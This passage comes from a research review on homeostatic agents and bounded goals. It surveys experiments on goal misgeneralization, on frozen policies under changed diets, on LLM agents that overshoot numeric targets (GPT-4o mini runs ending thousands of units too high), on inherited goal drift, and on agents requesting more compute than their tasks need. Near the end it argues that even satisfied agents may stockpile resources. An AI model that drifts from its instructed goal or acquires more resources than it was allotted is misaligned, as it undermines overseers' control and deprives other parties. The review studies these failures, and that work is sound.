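A simplified version shows how this produces the patterns. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, all values start at zero, and training raises the value of the current goal to 2. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are worth 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. Red rises to 1.5 and cross to 0.5, while diamond stays at 1 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. In the opposite order, cross ends at 1 and diamond at 0.5. If a blue diamond replaces the red diamond, the two goals share no feature,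 and all four features end at 1 in either order.

The full method has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Its average prediction error, measured as the divergence between predicted and observed choices, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. The error was 0.204 for a version that considered only the last stage of training, and 0.153 for one that ignored the order of the stages. This suggests that an agent's whole training history matters for its goals, but the order of events explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one learning algorithm, at most two stages and a single random seed for each agent.

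### From objects to levels

None of the agents in these experiments regulated an internal variable, but some of the lessons probably apply to agents that do. In Brown and Young's second stage, the old goal was usually absent, so agents lost no reward by still preferring it. Suppose a designer trains the robot to hold a charge of 100 and then retrains it with H\* = 80. If the robot retrains in a building with plenty of power, charging to 100 lowers its reward, and the old target should fade. But if the pads are too weak to raise the charge above 80, trying to charge to 100 earns as much as charging to 80. The old target could then survive retraining and reappear when the robot moves to a building with better pads.

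The preference scores don't apply to agents with setpoints. The scores rank objects by how much an agent wants them, but a single score can't represent a pellet that is worth eating at a level of 50 and avoiding at 110. Reaching an object also ended the episode, so no agent had to decide when it had enough.

The failure rates don't carry over to homeostatic agents either, and these agents may well do better. In CoinRun training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent had no reason to distinguish the two. A robot with plenty of power and a constant drain returns to its setpoint repeatedly within one episode, and each time it can overcharge and be penalised. Far more than 2% of the cases in such training therefore separate holding the setpoint from always charging. The worry that an agent has learned only to charge applies mainly to agents that were never full in training.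 Researchers have also tested agents with internal variables in changed environments, and those tests give more direct evidence than the maze results.

### A test that would separate the rules

To find out what the pellet agent has learned, a researcher can freeze its policy, set its internal level directly and vary the food. Doubling the size of the pellets isn't enough, because the agent might have learned to eat until its level has risen by 50. From a start of 50, that rule also ends at 100. The table shows how many pellets an agent would eat under each rule in three tests:

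| Rule | Starts at 50, ten pellets of 25 | Starts at 20, twenty pellets of 10 | Starts at 120, ten pellets of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat until the level is 100 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Eat until the level has risen by 50 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Eat five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Eat everything | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Each rule would produce a different pattern of results across these tests. Other rules require additional tests. If the agent stops eating after a fixed time, moving the pellets further apart will make it eat fewer. If it regulates a sensor reading, changing that reading without changing the true level will change how much it eats.

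The researcher should run the tests on two groups of agents, each trained from several random seeds. One group trains with food so scarce that the level never passes 100, and the other with enough food to overshoot. If only the first group overeats, the likely cause is its lack of experience with levels above 100. If both do, the cause is something else, perhaps the network or too little training.

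An agent that eats at 120 might also lack the competence to leave food alone. *Goal Misgeneralization* provisionally counts an agent as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little extra training, compared with learning it from scratch. To test this, the researcher could train a copy of the agent for a few episodes with surplus food. If the copy soon stops at 100, the original already had the necessary skills but was using them to pursue something else.

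If an agent keeps learning during the test, only the choices it makes before experiencing any consequences of the new conditions are evidence of what it learned to pursue in training. The rats that pressed less after a meal, for example, could have learned what pellets were now worth from each one they earned during the test.

The result may also lie between what the rules predict, as it did with the agents that collected some surplus shields. Suppose the pellet agent stops at 130. If it stops there from every starting level and with every size of pellet, it has a behavioural target of 130 and competently regulates its level around the wrong value. If its stopping point changes with the number of pellets in the room, it is still responding to the supply and would stop at a higher level in a larger room with more pellets.

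## How have homeostatic agents behaved when their environment changed?

Suppose the robot moves to a colder building, where its charge drops to 90 and then climbs back to 100 within a week. If the robot was still learning, the recovery shows that its reward still favoured a charge of 100 and that training could restore it. But a robot that arrived with a different target might also have learned to hold 100 in that week. Only a test with the policy frozen before the move would show whether the behavioural target carried over.

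Most researchers who have changed the conditions of agents with explicit internal variables let the agents keep learning, as Keramati and Gutkin did when they cut the dose in their simulations. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* is the one clear exception here. Others may exist, but the evidence that a setpoint survives in a frozen policy comes mostly from this experiment.

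### A frozen policy on a new diet

The experiment used a simulated four-legged animal with two internal levels, one for a red nutrient and one for a blue nutrient, each with a setpoint of 0. The animal lost 0.00015 units of each nutrient per step, and it died if either level went above 1 or below −1. A neural network controlled its eight joints and received both levels and the distance and direction of nearby food balls as inputs. During training, a red ball added 0.1 to the red level only, and a blue ball added 0.1 to the blue level only.

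After training, the researchers fixed the network's parameters and changed the food. The animal still found ten balls of each colour, but all of them now contained the same mixture. At one extreme, each ball added 0.08 red and 0.02 blue, and at the other, the amounts were reversed. The researchers ran 20 sessions of 8,000 steps for each mixture.

They also compared three kinds of metabolism. In the first, the two nutrients are independent. In the second, a surplus of one nutrient makes up for a shortage of the other. In the third, the red level never changes, so the animal only has to regulate blue.

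What the new food demanded of the policy depended on the metabolism. To see this, suppose an animal starts at its setpoint. Over 8,000 steps it loses 1.2 units of each nutrient that it uses, which gives the following numbers of balls for a session:

| Metabolism | Balls needed with the training food | Best number with the red-rich food | Can the animal stay near its setpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent nutrients | 24 | About 18 | No |
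| Surplus covers shortage | 24 | 24 | Yes |
| Only blue matters | 12 | 60 | Yes |

The trained animals' total intake broadly followed the curve that nutritional biologists expect for each metabolism. For the second metabolism, this match is weak evidence that the policy was still regulating anything. An animal that ignored its internal state and always ate 24 balls would have produced the same curve, because its body converts whatever mixture it eats.

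The third metabolism is a better test because the red-rich food required the animal to eat five times as many balls as in training. If it had kept eating at its old rate, its blue level would have ended at −0.96, close to death. The frozen policy must therefore have been responding to the blue level, and the intake curve suggests that it was still regulating toward roughly the same target.

When the nutrients were independent, the animals could not reach their setpoint on the red-rich food, because every ball added four times as much red as blue. The best compromise, about 18 balls, would leave an animal 0.24 above its red setpoint and 0.84 below its blue one. The animals' intake differed more from the expected curve in this case. The researchers suggest that animals short of blue kept collecting blue balls, as they had in training, though the balls now contained mostly red. If so, the policy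 had partly learned to pursue a colour instead of a nutrient, as the maze agents learned to pursue a proxy for the reward.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers kept the nutrients independent but weighted deviations in blue up to 16 times as heavily as deviations in red. The greater the weight on blue, the more the frozen policy protected its blue intake on the new food and let its red intake vary. So the priorities in the training reward also carried over to the new diet, at least approximately.

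The study measured total intake after the food changed, but did not report how far the internal levels were from their setpoints. We can partly work this out, because an animal's final level is its starting level plus its intake minus its losses. For example, an intake of blue 10% below the required 1.2 units would leave the blue level 0.12 lower. But we can't work out from the total how far the level strayed during the session. The target intake also came from watching the trained animals eat in the training environment, so the comparison tests whether their behavioural target stayed the same, not whether it matched the setpoint to begin with.

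The published averages cover only animals that survived all 8,000 steps, which excludes the worst regulators. This exclusion affects the averages most when the nutrients are independent. With the red-rich food, an animal that starts at its setpoint must eat between 11 and 27 balls to survive, so no survivor can be very far from the ideal of 18. When only blue matters, an animal can survive on 11 to 109 balls, so survival alone doesn't explain an intake near the expected 60.

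### One learner or several

An agent with several needs can learn from a single reward that combines them, or it can have a separate learner for each need. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared these two designs in a grid world with four resources in different places. For each resource, the agent had an internal level that started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 per step and had a setpoint of 5.

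The single learner's reward was the reduction in a drive that combined all four needs. The modular agent had four learners, each rewarded for only one need. Each learner estimated the value of every possible move for its own need. The agent added the four estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total.

Halfway through a run of 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value that neither agent had experienced. Both agents continued to learn. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single learner's were disrupted and didn't clearly recover. The paper plots the levels of 50 agents of each design over time but gives no number for their deviation after the change.

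The comparison was fair in some respects. Both agents had about 1.09 million trainable parameters, and the discount factor of 0.5 had worked best for the single learner. But fixing the fourth level at 20 also changed the single learner's reward for the other three needs, which makes the result harder to interpret.

The single learner's drive was the square root of the sum of the deviations, each raised to the fourth power. Suppose one need is 1 unit short and the others are at their setpoints. Meeting that need lowers the drive from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. Once the fourth level is stuck at 20, 15 units above its setpoint, it adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum. Meeting the same need now lowers the drive from about 225.002 to 225, for a reward of about 0.002. In the modular agent, the learner responsible for that need would still receive a reward of 1.

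This is an extreme case of the effect described earlier, in which an unrelated need makes an outcome less rewarding. The best behaviour for the other three needs hardly changes, because it still reduces the drive. But the reward differences the agent must learn from are hundreds of times smaller, so errors in the network's estimates could easily hide them.

Dulberg and colleagues give a different explanation, that separate learners might be more robust because each can learn to ignore features that don't matter for its own need. Every learner in the modular agent saw all four levels, including the one stuck at 20, so each had to cope with an unfamiliar input. Both explanations could be partly right.

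Freezing the single learner's policy would help to show whether the unfamiliar input or the reward caused its failure. If it failed as soon as the fourth level changed, even when frozen, the cause would be the unfamiliar input. If it performed well while frozen and got worse only with further learning, the reward would be the more likely cause. Another useful control would be a single learner whose drive is the plain sum of the squared deviations. Its reward for meeting one need wouldn't depend on the others, so it would separate the effect of having several learners from the effect of the drive's shape.

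*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extends the comparison to various changing environments. Modular agents were again more robust than single learners, and they also coped better as the number of needs grew. The study attributes this both to a more efficient representation of the problem and to exploration that happens without explicit instruction. When one need determines where the agent goes, the learners for the other needs gain experience of places they wouldn't have chosen.

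Both advantages help an agent learn, so they are good reasons to expect a modular agent to recover faster after a change. But we can't infer from them whether a frozen modular policy would keep its targets in a new environment.

### Networks that regulate their own learning

Some researchers have applied homeostasis to the learning process instead of to something like energy. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while it regulated its own *learning rate*, which determines how much each example changes the network. Digits from 5 to 9 can raise the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 can lower it. Once every 100 images, the network simulates a round of training on its recent images, once with its existing rate and once with the rate the current digit would produce. It adopts the new rate if that gives better accuracy.

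To change the environment, the researchers swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so the correct label for every 0 might become 9. Without swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the homeostatic one. With a swap every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The researchers found the same pattern with pictures of clothing.

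These networks adapted well, but the experiment has little to do with whether a setpoint stays put, because the learning rate had no setpoint. Each network searched for a rate that worked, and the researchers measured its accuracy. When periods with many swaps alternated with calm ones, the network raised its rate during the busy periods and mostly failed to lower it afterwards, which may be why it did relatively poorly in later calm periods.

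The comparison was also limited to two alternatives, one with a constant learning rate and one whose rate changed at random. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test standard methods for adjusting learning rates, such as Adam. Another useful control would have been a network with its learning rate fixed at the higher value the homeostatic network had settled on, because rapid relabelling probably favours fast learning of any kind.

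It's also unclear how much the homeostatic design contributed. The researchers argue that the network has a stake in recognising digits correctly, since a mistake would lead it to mispredict how a digit will affect it. But in their published pseudocode, the network's own prediction of the digit determines the effect, so the actual change always matches the expected one. A network that randomly chose whether to try a higher or lower rate, and then made the same comparison, might do just as well.

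Older work had a more explicit target. In 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo simulated robots that approached lights and whose neural connections changed when their neural activity left a set range. Man and colleagues describe how such robots regained their normal behaviour after their visual field was inverted. But the robots regulated neural activity, which can in principle return to its range without the robot returning to the light. Iizuka and Di Paolo later worked on strengthening the link between keeping activity in range and approaching the light.

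Performance can recover even when the regulated variable does not. In *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, Tiwari (2025) trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. Each agent had a variable called stress, which rose when results were worse than predicted and made the agent learn faster. After 500 episodes, Tiwari roughly tripled gravity and doubled the mass of the pole. The agents regained 90% of their performance within 50 episodes, but their stress rose from 0 to about 4 and stayed there, even though the design's stated aim is to keep such variables near a setpoint.

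Standard agents never recovered in Tiwari's experiment, but they were severely handicapped by their learning rate, which had decayed to 0.00001 by the time gravity changed. Stress raised the other agents' rate to about 0.0018, 180 times higher. A version with the effect of stress switched off also failed. This version is a fairer comparison, because its rate would have been 0.0003 according to Tiwari's formula. Even so, an ordinary agent with a constant rate of 0.0018 might have recovered just as quickly.

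### Agents that stayed in one environment

Some of the best-known homeostatic agents haven't faced a changed environment in the published experiments. The continuous-time agent of Laurencon and colleagues eventually kept both of its resource levels close to their setpoints, and still did so in runs of 14,000 iterations. It could therefore keep regulating for a long time in its training environment, but the resources never moved and there was no comparison agent.

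Laurencon and colleagues had also kept the resources in fixed places in their earlier version, to check whether the agent had learned where to go. Their equations allow the agent's body to change with age and its surroundings to change with the seasons, but neither simulation tested this. Moving the resources would be an easy next step, but it would mainly test the agent's knowledge of the map. A frozen agent might walk to the old location and starve even if its policy still favoured the right levels. A researcher could learn more about the target by leaving the resources in place and doubling the amount the agent gets from each unit it consumes.

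Yoshida and colleagues have also worked with a robot. They cite that work in their 2025 review when they describe homeostatic reinforcement learning as "a robust motivational framework capable of operating in real-world systems". Getting a robot to regulate itself outside a simulation is an achievement, but calling the framework robust requires more evidence, such as how far the robot's internal variables move from their setpoints when its body or surroundings change, and whether a robot with an ordinary reward would do worse.

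In 2024 Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö published a set of gridworld benchmarks that include homeostatic needs. The benchmarks test, among other things, whether an agent keeps maximising something it needs only in a limited amount. Overconsumption in a familiar environment isn't evidence that a target has shifted, since the agent may never have learned the right one. But researchers could use similar worlds to test for a shift by training an agent until it regulates well, then stopping its learning and changing the food supply.

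### Are homeostatic agents more robust?

The experiments that changed the environment support the claim less directly than their headline results might suggest:

| Experiment | Comparison agent | Still learning? | Regulated variable after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors* | None without homeostatic reward | No | Total intake reported, but not deviation |
| Dulberg and colleagues | Single homeostatic learner | Yes | Levels plotted, with no figure for deviation |
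| Man and colleagues | Constant or random learning rate | Yes | Learning rate plotted, but it had no setpoint |
| Tiwari | Standard agents, one with a decayed learning rate | Yes | Stress stayed at about 4 |

Both agents in the experiment by Dulberg and colleagues were homeostatic, so it can show which homeostatic design copes better with a stuck variable, but not whether homeostatic agents cope better than others. The two experiments with non-homeostatic comparisons didn't involve a bodily need. They suggest that an agent should learn faster after its environment changes, which is useful but doesn't require setpoints.

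To compare how robust agents are, we would have to measure how much further each one strays from the setpoint when conditions change. Comparing only their deviations after the change could make a homeostatic agent look robust when it isn't. Laurencon and colleagues mention an earlier study by Yoshida's group in which a simple reward for capturing food did not lead to homeostatic behaviour. An agent trained this way would probably be far from the setpoint in any environment, because it has no incentive to stop eating. If a homeostatic agent's average deviation rises from 2 to 12 and a food-seeking agent's rises from 30 to 33, the homeostatic agent still regulates better, but the change harmed it more.

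An even better comparison would be an agent with the same inputs and a reward that penalises its deviation from the setpoint at every step. As shown earlier, a suitable penalty of this kind has the same best policy as drive reduction, so any difference in robustness would have to come from how the agents learn. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether the drive-reduction reward adds any robustness beyond what comes from giving the agent a sensible goal.

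The agents' inputs also make some tests easier than they look. The agents of Laurencon and colleagues receive their deviation from the setpoint as an input, and the simulated animal in the diet experiment effectively does too, because both its setpoints are 0. Such a policy only has to learn to eat when the number is negative and stop when it is positive, so it doesn't need to store a target.

This may be one of the more reliable ways to build a robot, but if the robot holds its charge in a new building, it does so partly because a sensor keeps reporting the error. Dulberg and colleagues' agents observed their raw levels instead, so their networks had to learn where the setpoint was. When the researchers trained single learners with a range of setpoints, the learners' levels settled close to each one, usually slightly below it. Freezing those agents and then changing how much of each resource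 they absorb would be a stronger test of a *learned* setpoint than the diet experiment.

All of these environments are also small. The diet experiment has a realistic body to control, but only two nutrients and two colours of food, and the grid world has four resources that never run out. A small world lets researchers see exactly what changed, but it also offers fewer proxies for the agent to pursue by mistake. Neither experiment made the agent's reading of its internal state differ from the true value, so they don't show how a trained policy would respond to an incorrect reading.

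The diet experiment gives some reason for optimism. When only the blue nutrient mattered, an animal with a frozen policy apparently adjusted to food with a fifth as much of it per ball. The obvious follow-up is to repeat the experiment, record the blue level at every step, include all the deaths, and add an otherwise identical animal that can't sense its blue level. If the second animal starves on the new food while the first keeps its blue level near 0, the sensed need must be controlling how much the animal eats, rather than a general habit of eating.

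## Do language-model agents hold to the bounded targets they are given?

The agents described so far learned what to pursue from rewards during training. A language-model agent usually gets its target from written instructions instead, called a *prompt*, such as an instruction to keep a level near 100. At each step, the trained model receives the prompt along with any earlier actions and their results, then replies with an action. Its parameters stay the same, but this history grows and can change what it does.

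Experiments on these agents can therefore show whether a model that starts out pursuing a bounded target is still pursuing it 50 or 100 steps later, but not whether a setpoint learned in training survives a change of environment.

### One target or two

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, which they revised in February 2026, gave two models from 2024 a text-only relative of the gridworld benchmarks mentioned earlier. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and each completed 10 runs of 100 steps. At every step the model read the level of an internal variable and replied with a whole number, the amount to consume. The level then changed by a simple rule:

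new level = old level + amount consumed + random change

The target was 100, and a deviation of up to 10 in either direction carried no penalty. In the published runs, the random changes ranged from −7 to 5, so a level tended to fall if the model consumed nothing. Food was unlimited, but the model couldn't consume a negative amount, so after an overshoot it could only wait for the level to fall. The model earned rewards for consuming as well as for staying near the target, and it received them as separate numbers instead of a single total.

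This task is easy because the best action depends only on the current level. The model should consume roughly what is missing, or nothing if nothing is missing. With one target, both models mostly kept the level close to 100. Two independent levels only require the same calculation twice, but both models often drove one of the levels far beyond its target.

### Three runaway runs

In GPT-4o mini's most extreme run, the second level, B, ended almost 11,000 above its target. The table gives the deviations at the end of selected steps:

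| Step | Consumed for A | Consumed for B | Deviation of A | Deviation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | −2 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | 24 |
| 26 | 0 | 20 | −4 | 284 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | 6 | 418 |
| 45 | 0 | 80 | −2 | 955 |
| 46 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 948 |
| 47 | 0 | 85 | 2 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |

The model first made the error at step 8, when it consumed 5 more units of B although B was already 3 units above its target. From step 31 it raised the portion of B by 5 at nearly every step, and B's deviation from its target passed 10,000 at step 96. A stayed within 10 units of its target in every published step, so the model was still reading its messages and could still regulate a level. When A ran low, the model consumed A and no B for one step, then resumed its increasing portions of B where it had left off.

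Another run looked fine for about 40 steps. Pihlakas and Kuriakose date the runaway from step 42, when B was 1 unit above its target and the model consumed 4. But the replies suggest that the model had stopped regulating B earlier. At steps 38, 39 and 40 it consumed 2, 3 and 2 units, although B was already above its target each time. Random drops of 5 and 4 cancelled most of the excess, so the problem would not have been visible from B's level alone. By step 51 the model was consuming 8 units with B far above its target, and B finished 227 units too high.

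*Goal drift* is the usual name for an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as hard to detect in real time because each action looks plausible by itself. An extra portion of 2 units looks plausible, but one of 325 doesn't, and a simple alarm on the level would have caught this runaway early.

In a third run, the model abandoned a recovery that was working. At step 62, B was 48 units above its target. The model consumed almost nothing for the next four steps, and the excess fell to 31. It then started consuming 5 units at a time and finished 131 above the target. According to Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, models that run away like this usually don't recover.

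### Is the prompt to blame?

Some overshooting could be a sensible response to the rewards. The model was rewarded for consuming, and the first 10 units of excess carried no penalty, so it had an incentive to stay in the upper part of the band. This incentive can't explain a deviation of 227, let alone one of 10,000. Pihlakas (2025) adds in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* that the rewards became negative and the model did not respond to them.

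The prompt's wording might also have encouraged excess. It ended with an instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" and contained no explicit warning that too much of a resource was harmful, although it mentioned a range around the target within which deviations went unpenalised. But the single-target prompt had the same features, and both models mostly regulated well with it, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. It might matter more when the model has two levels to manage.

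A bigger weakness is that Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that averages would hide the failures, because runaways start at different steps and can affect either level. These are good reasons not to average the levels, but the failed runs could still be counted. The three runaways above come from GPT-4o mini's ten runs with two targets, so at least 30% of those runs failed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a milder problem in the published excerpt for this task, where it consumed only 0 or 7 units of each resource at a time, however much was missing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that it also drove levels far past their targets, but they don't say how often.

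### Why would a model overshoot?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following the instructions. It may fall back on maximising when it is uncertain, since more is better in most reinforcement learning tasks. Or it may have trouble with several objectives because its training added rewards together, which lets a very good result on one objective make up for neglecting another. They propose training with concave rewards to fix this. They also speculate that long, repetitive tasks push the model's internal activity towards erratic behaviour, which they compare, with some caution, to boredom or fatigue.

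The most extreme run looks more like copying than maximising. The agent took 85 units of B, as a model continuing the series 75, 80 would. Food was unlimited, so an agent maximising B would have had no reason to take 85 units when it could have taken 85,000.

Similar series appear in two other tests. In one, GPT-4o mini could harvest 10 units a step, divided between two resources. Each further unit of a resource was worth less than the last, so the best strategy was to balance them, and the prompt hinted at this. In one run the model took 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and then 10 units of the second resource, and stayed at 10 until the end. In the other test, which rewarded sustainable harvesting, it began repeating 2, 3, 4 and continued long after the stock had levelled off at 20 units. Copying could explain both the rise to 10 and the repeated cycle, whereas a default to maximising fits only the rise.

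But copying doesn't explain why the runaways occur only with two targets, since the model also reads a history of its own actions in single-target runs. In the abstract of a later version, *BioBlue* favours the copying explanation and calls this an open question.

Chance may explain part of the difference between single-target and two-target runs. A model with two targets produces two series of actions, and the run fails if either series runs away. If the true failure rate with two targets is 30% and the two series fail independently, each series runs away about 16% of the time. At that rate, ten single-target runs would include no runaways about one time in six. Chance would be a much weaker explanation if far more than three of the ten two-target runs failed, so the counts are needed to judge it.

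Pihlakas has proposed tests that could help to separate the explanations. Each would predict roughly the following:

| Test | Copying its own actions | Defaulting to maximising | Trouble with several targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only the current levels, with no history | Runaways stop | Runaways continue | Runaways continue |
| Insert an invented runaway into the history | The model continues it | Little effect | Little effect |
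| Describe penalties instead of rewards | Little effect | Fewer runaways | Little effect |
| Add more targets | Similar rate per target | Similar rate per target | Higher rate per target |

The first test needs some care because, as Pihlakas points out, a model without a history could still infer from an extreme level that a runaway was under way and add to it. Researchers could avoid this by starting near the target. They could also start at 150 with no history, to see whether the model waits for the level to fall. If it consumed more instead, it would not be copying its own earlier replies.

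### How a history of mistakes affects later steps

Experiments on a different task make copying more plausible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running total. They made more errors when their own earlier errors were in the history. Performance improved significantly when the researchers showed them only their most recent turns. Asking them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

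Cutting the history worked because the task didn't depend on distant events. The homeostasis task doesn't either, so the same change could be tried there. However, adding incorrectly and seeking more and more of something are different failures, and a model could be prone to one without the other.

According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), that work also found that larger models were no less affected by earlier errors, but that the effect disappeared when models reasoned in writing before they answered. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the homeostasis prompts with only numbers. A model that first wrote "B is 30 too high, so I should wait" might well avoid the runaway.

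### What about newer models?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the homeostasis experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether current models fail in this way. A repeat would take little work or compute, since the code is public and each run needs only 100 short replies.

The closest evidence comes from Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They asked models to run a simulated investment fund for maximum profit while messages from stakeholders urged them to favour the environment. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1. When the whole budget is invested, the score is the share of money in stocks that go against the assigned goal.

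GPT-4o mini drifted from its target, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Results for GPT-4o mini are therefore a poor guide to how later models behave under ordinary conditions.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and then had another model continue for 10. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without written reasoning generally kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal.

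A model's own history could have a similar effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the instructions at the top of the history to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, but the reasoning version of Claude usually adopted it. Since the researchers didn't announce the change, some models may not have noticed it.

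One variant, which is closer to a bounded target, required the models to reduce emissions past a threshold and then return to maximising profit. GPT-4o mini had trouble noticing when to switch, but the newer models noticed consistently. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after the longer version of this task, most recognised that the emissions goal was finished and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got its drift score to zero within ten steps.

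Some of this drift may reflect unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't say that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal, but it didn't drift with a more explicit prompt. The models also recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to put patients in order. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made the right action clearer, which would fit with how easy it is to hold a single homeostatic level.

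Unlike the homeostasis task, these experiments used a goal with no upper limit, profit, which conflicted directly with the environmental goal. A model that holds to profit under pressure shows that it can keep a goal, but not that it can recognise when it has enough of something. The newer models' resistance to drift is mildly encouraging for bounded targets, but their tendency to continue another model's drift suggests that earlier drift in the history could still lead them off target.

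### Asking for more than the task needs

A model can also miss a bounded target on its first move, before it has any actions to copy. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw what all four tasks needed and how valuable they were, then made a single request. If the requests exceeded 100 units in total, each agent got a share in proportion to its request.

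With instructions to maximise its own payoff and no cap on requests, GPT-4.1 Mini didn't ask for more than its task needed. Its mean overclaim ratio was 0, and the allocation was 99.7% efficient. With instructions to maximise the whole group's welfare, the ratio rose to 0.64 and efficiency fell to 82.5%. If the ratio is the excess divided by the need, an agent that needed 20 units would have asked for about 33 on average.

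Some agents reasoned that serving the group justified requesting enough for the wider system, but doing so can hurt the group. Suppose four agents each need 20 units for their tasks, and a supply of 100 units is divided in proportion to their requests. If each agent requests 20, they all get enough. If one requests 80 on behalf of the group, requests total 140, so that agent gets about 57 units and the other three get about 14 each, too little for their tasks. The stated needs haven't changed, but the agent now aims at the group's total instead of its own. The equivalent in a homeostatic agent would be reinterpreting its setpoint.

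The experiment also tried several rules for requests. These are GPT-4.1 Mini's results when its goal was the group's welfare:

| Rule | Mean overclaim ratio | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.639 | 82.5% |
| Cap of 30, number hidden | 0.022 | 95.8% |
| Cap of 30, number visible | 0.071 | 90.3% |
| Visible cap, plus an instruction to request only what the task needs | 0 | 93.0% |
| Higher price when demand is high | 0.036 | 96.8% |

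Abdullah X found the effect of the welfare goal after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis to test. The evidence for it comes from one small model in 24 simulated situations. The comparison between rules is also exploratory. A cap affects efficiency in more than one way because it limits agents that really need more than 30 as well as those that overclaim.

A preplanned test examined whether seeing the cap of 30 changes agents' requests, with the allocation rule kept the same. Among agents that needed less than 30, none of 256 with a selfish goal and 2 of 256 with the welfare goal asked for exactly 30 when the cap was hidden. When agents could see the cap, these counts rose to 7 and 16, so a small minority treated it as a target.

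The instruction to request only what the task needs brought both counts back to zero. But each agent made only one request, so the result doesn't show how long such an instruction would keep working. In the harvesting task, the hint to balance the two resources improved results, but GPT-4o mini still climbed to 10 units a step in a run that included it.

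## Does an agent whose needs are met stop acquiring resources?

An agent may keep acquiring resources even if it limits how much it consumes. Suppose the target in the robot's reward function stays at 100, its meter is accurate, and its trained policy pursues a charge of 100. The robot should then stop charging at 100. But it might still stockpile spare batteries, because they would protect it from a later shortage without changing its present charge.

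### What satiation guarantees

The drive is zero at the setpoint, so taking in more charge raises it and earns a negative reward. If the drive stays at zero over a range of values, as in the unpenalised band in the language-model task, a small excess earns no reward.

The total reward is limited too, since it can't exceed the starting drive. A robot that starts at 60 can earn at most 40 points in the rest of its life, and one that starts at 100 can earn at most 0.

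The formula behind this ceiling also gives a floor. It subtracts a weighted average of the robot's future drives from its starting drive, with weights of 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, which add up to 1. The drive is never more than 100, its value when the battery is empty, so the average can't be more than 100 either. The best and worst policies therefore differ by at most 100 points, however long the robot operates. For a robot that earns a point per unit collected, this difference can grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

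The scale of the points is arbitrary, though. If the designer multiplies every reward by a thousand, the range grows to 100,000 points but the best policy stays the same. The bound affects behaviour only when the robot has to weigh its drive against something else measured in the same points, such as a penalty for effort.

The guarantee also depends on the robot estimating the effects of its actions correctly, because a robot at a dead pad can keep earning reward indefinitely. The guarantee doesn't limit lifetime consumption either, since a robot that loses one unit a minute has to take in 1,440 units a day for as long as it runs.

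### Storing against a failed delivery

Animals often act before they need anything. Keramati and Gutkin cite eating and drinking that begin before any detectable shortage. An agent at its setpoint can likewise have a good reason to acquire resources before it needs them.

Suppose an agent uses one unit a day and is sent one unit a day. Each delivery fails independently with probability 0.1. When a delivery fails, the agent takes a unit from its store, and it refills the store as soon as a delivery arrives. It loses 1 point for each day without a unit. With a store of n units, the agent goes without only if that day's delivery and the n before it all fail, which has probability 0.1^(n+1).

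| Units stored | Chance of going short on a given day | Average daily loss if storage costs 0.001 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.00401 |

If storage carries no penalty, the agent should never stop acquiring resources, because every extra unit makes it slightly better off. If the penalty is 0.001 points a day for each unit stored, the agent stores two, because a third would save only 0.0009 points a day.

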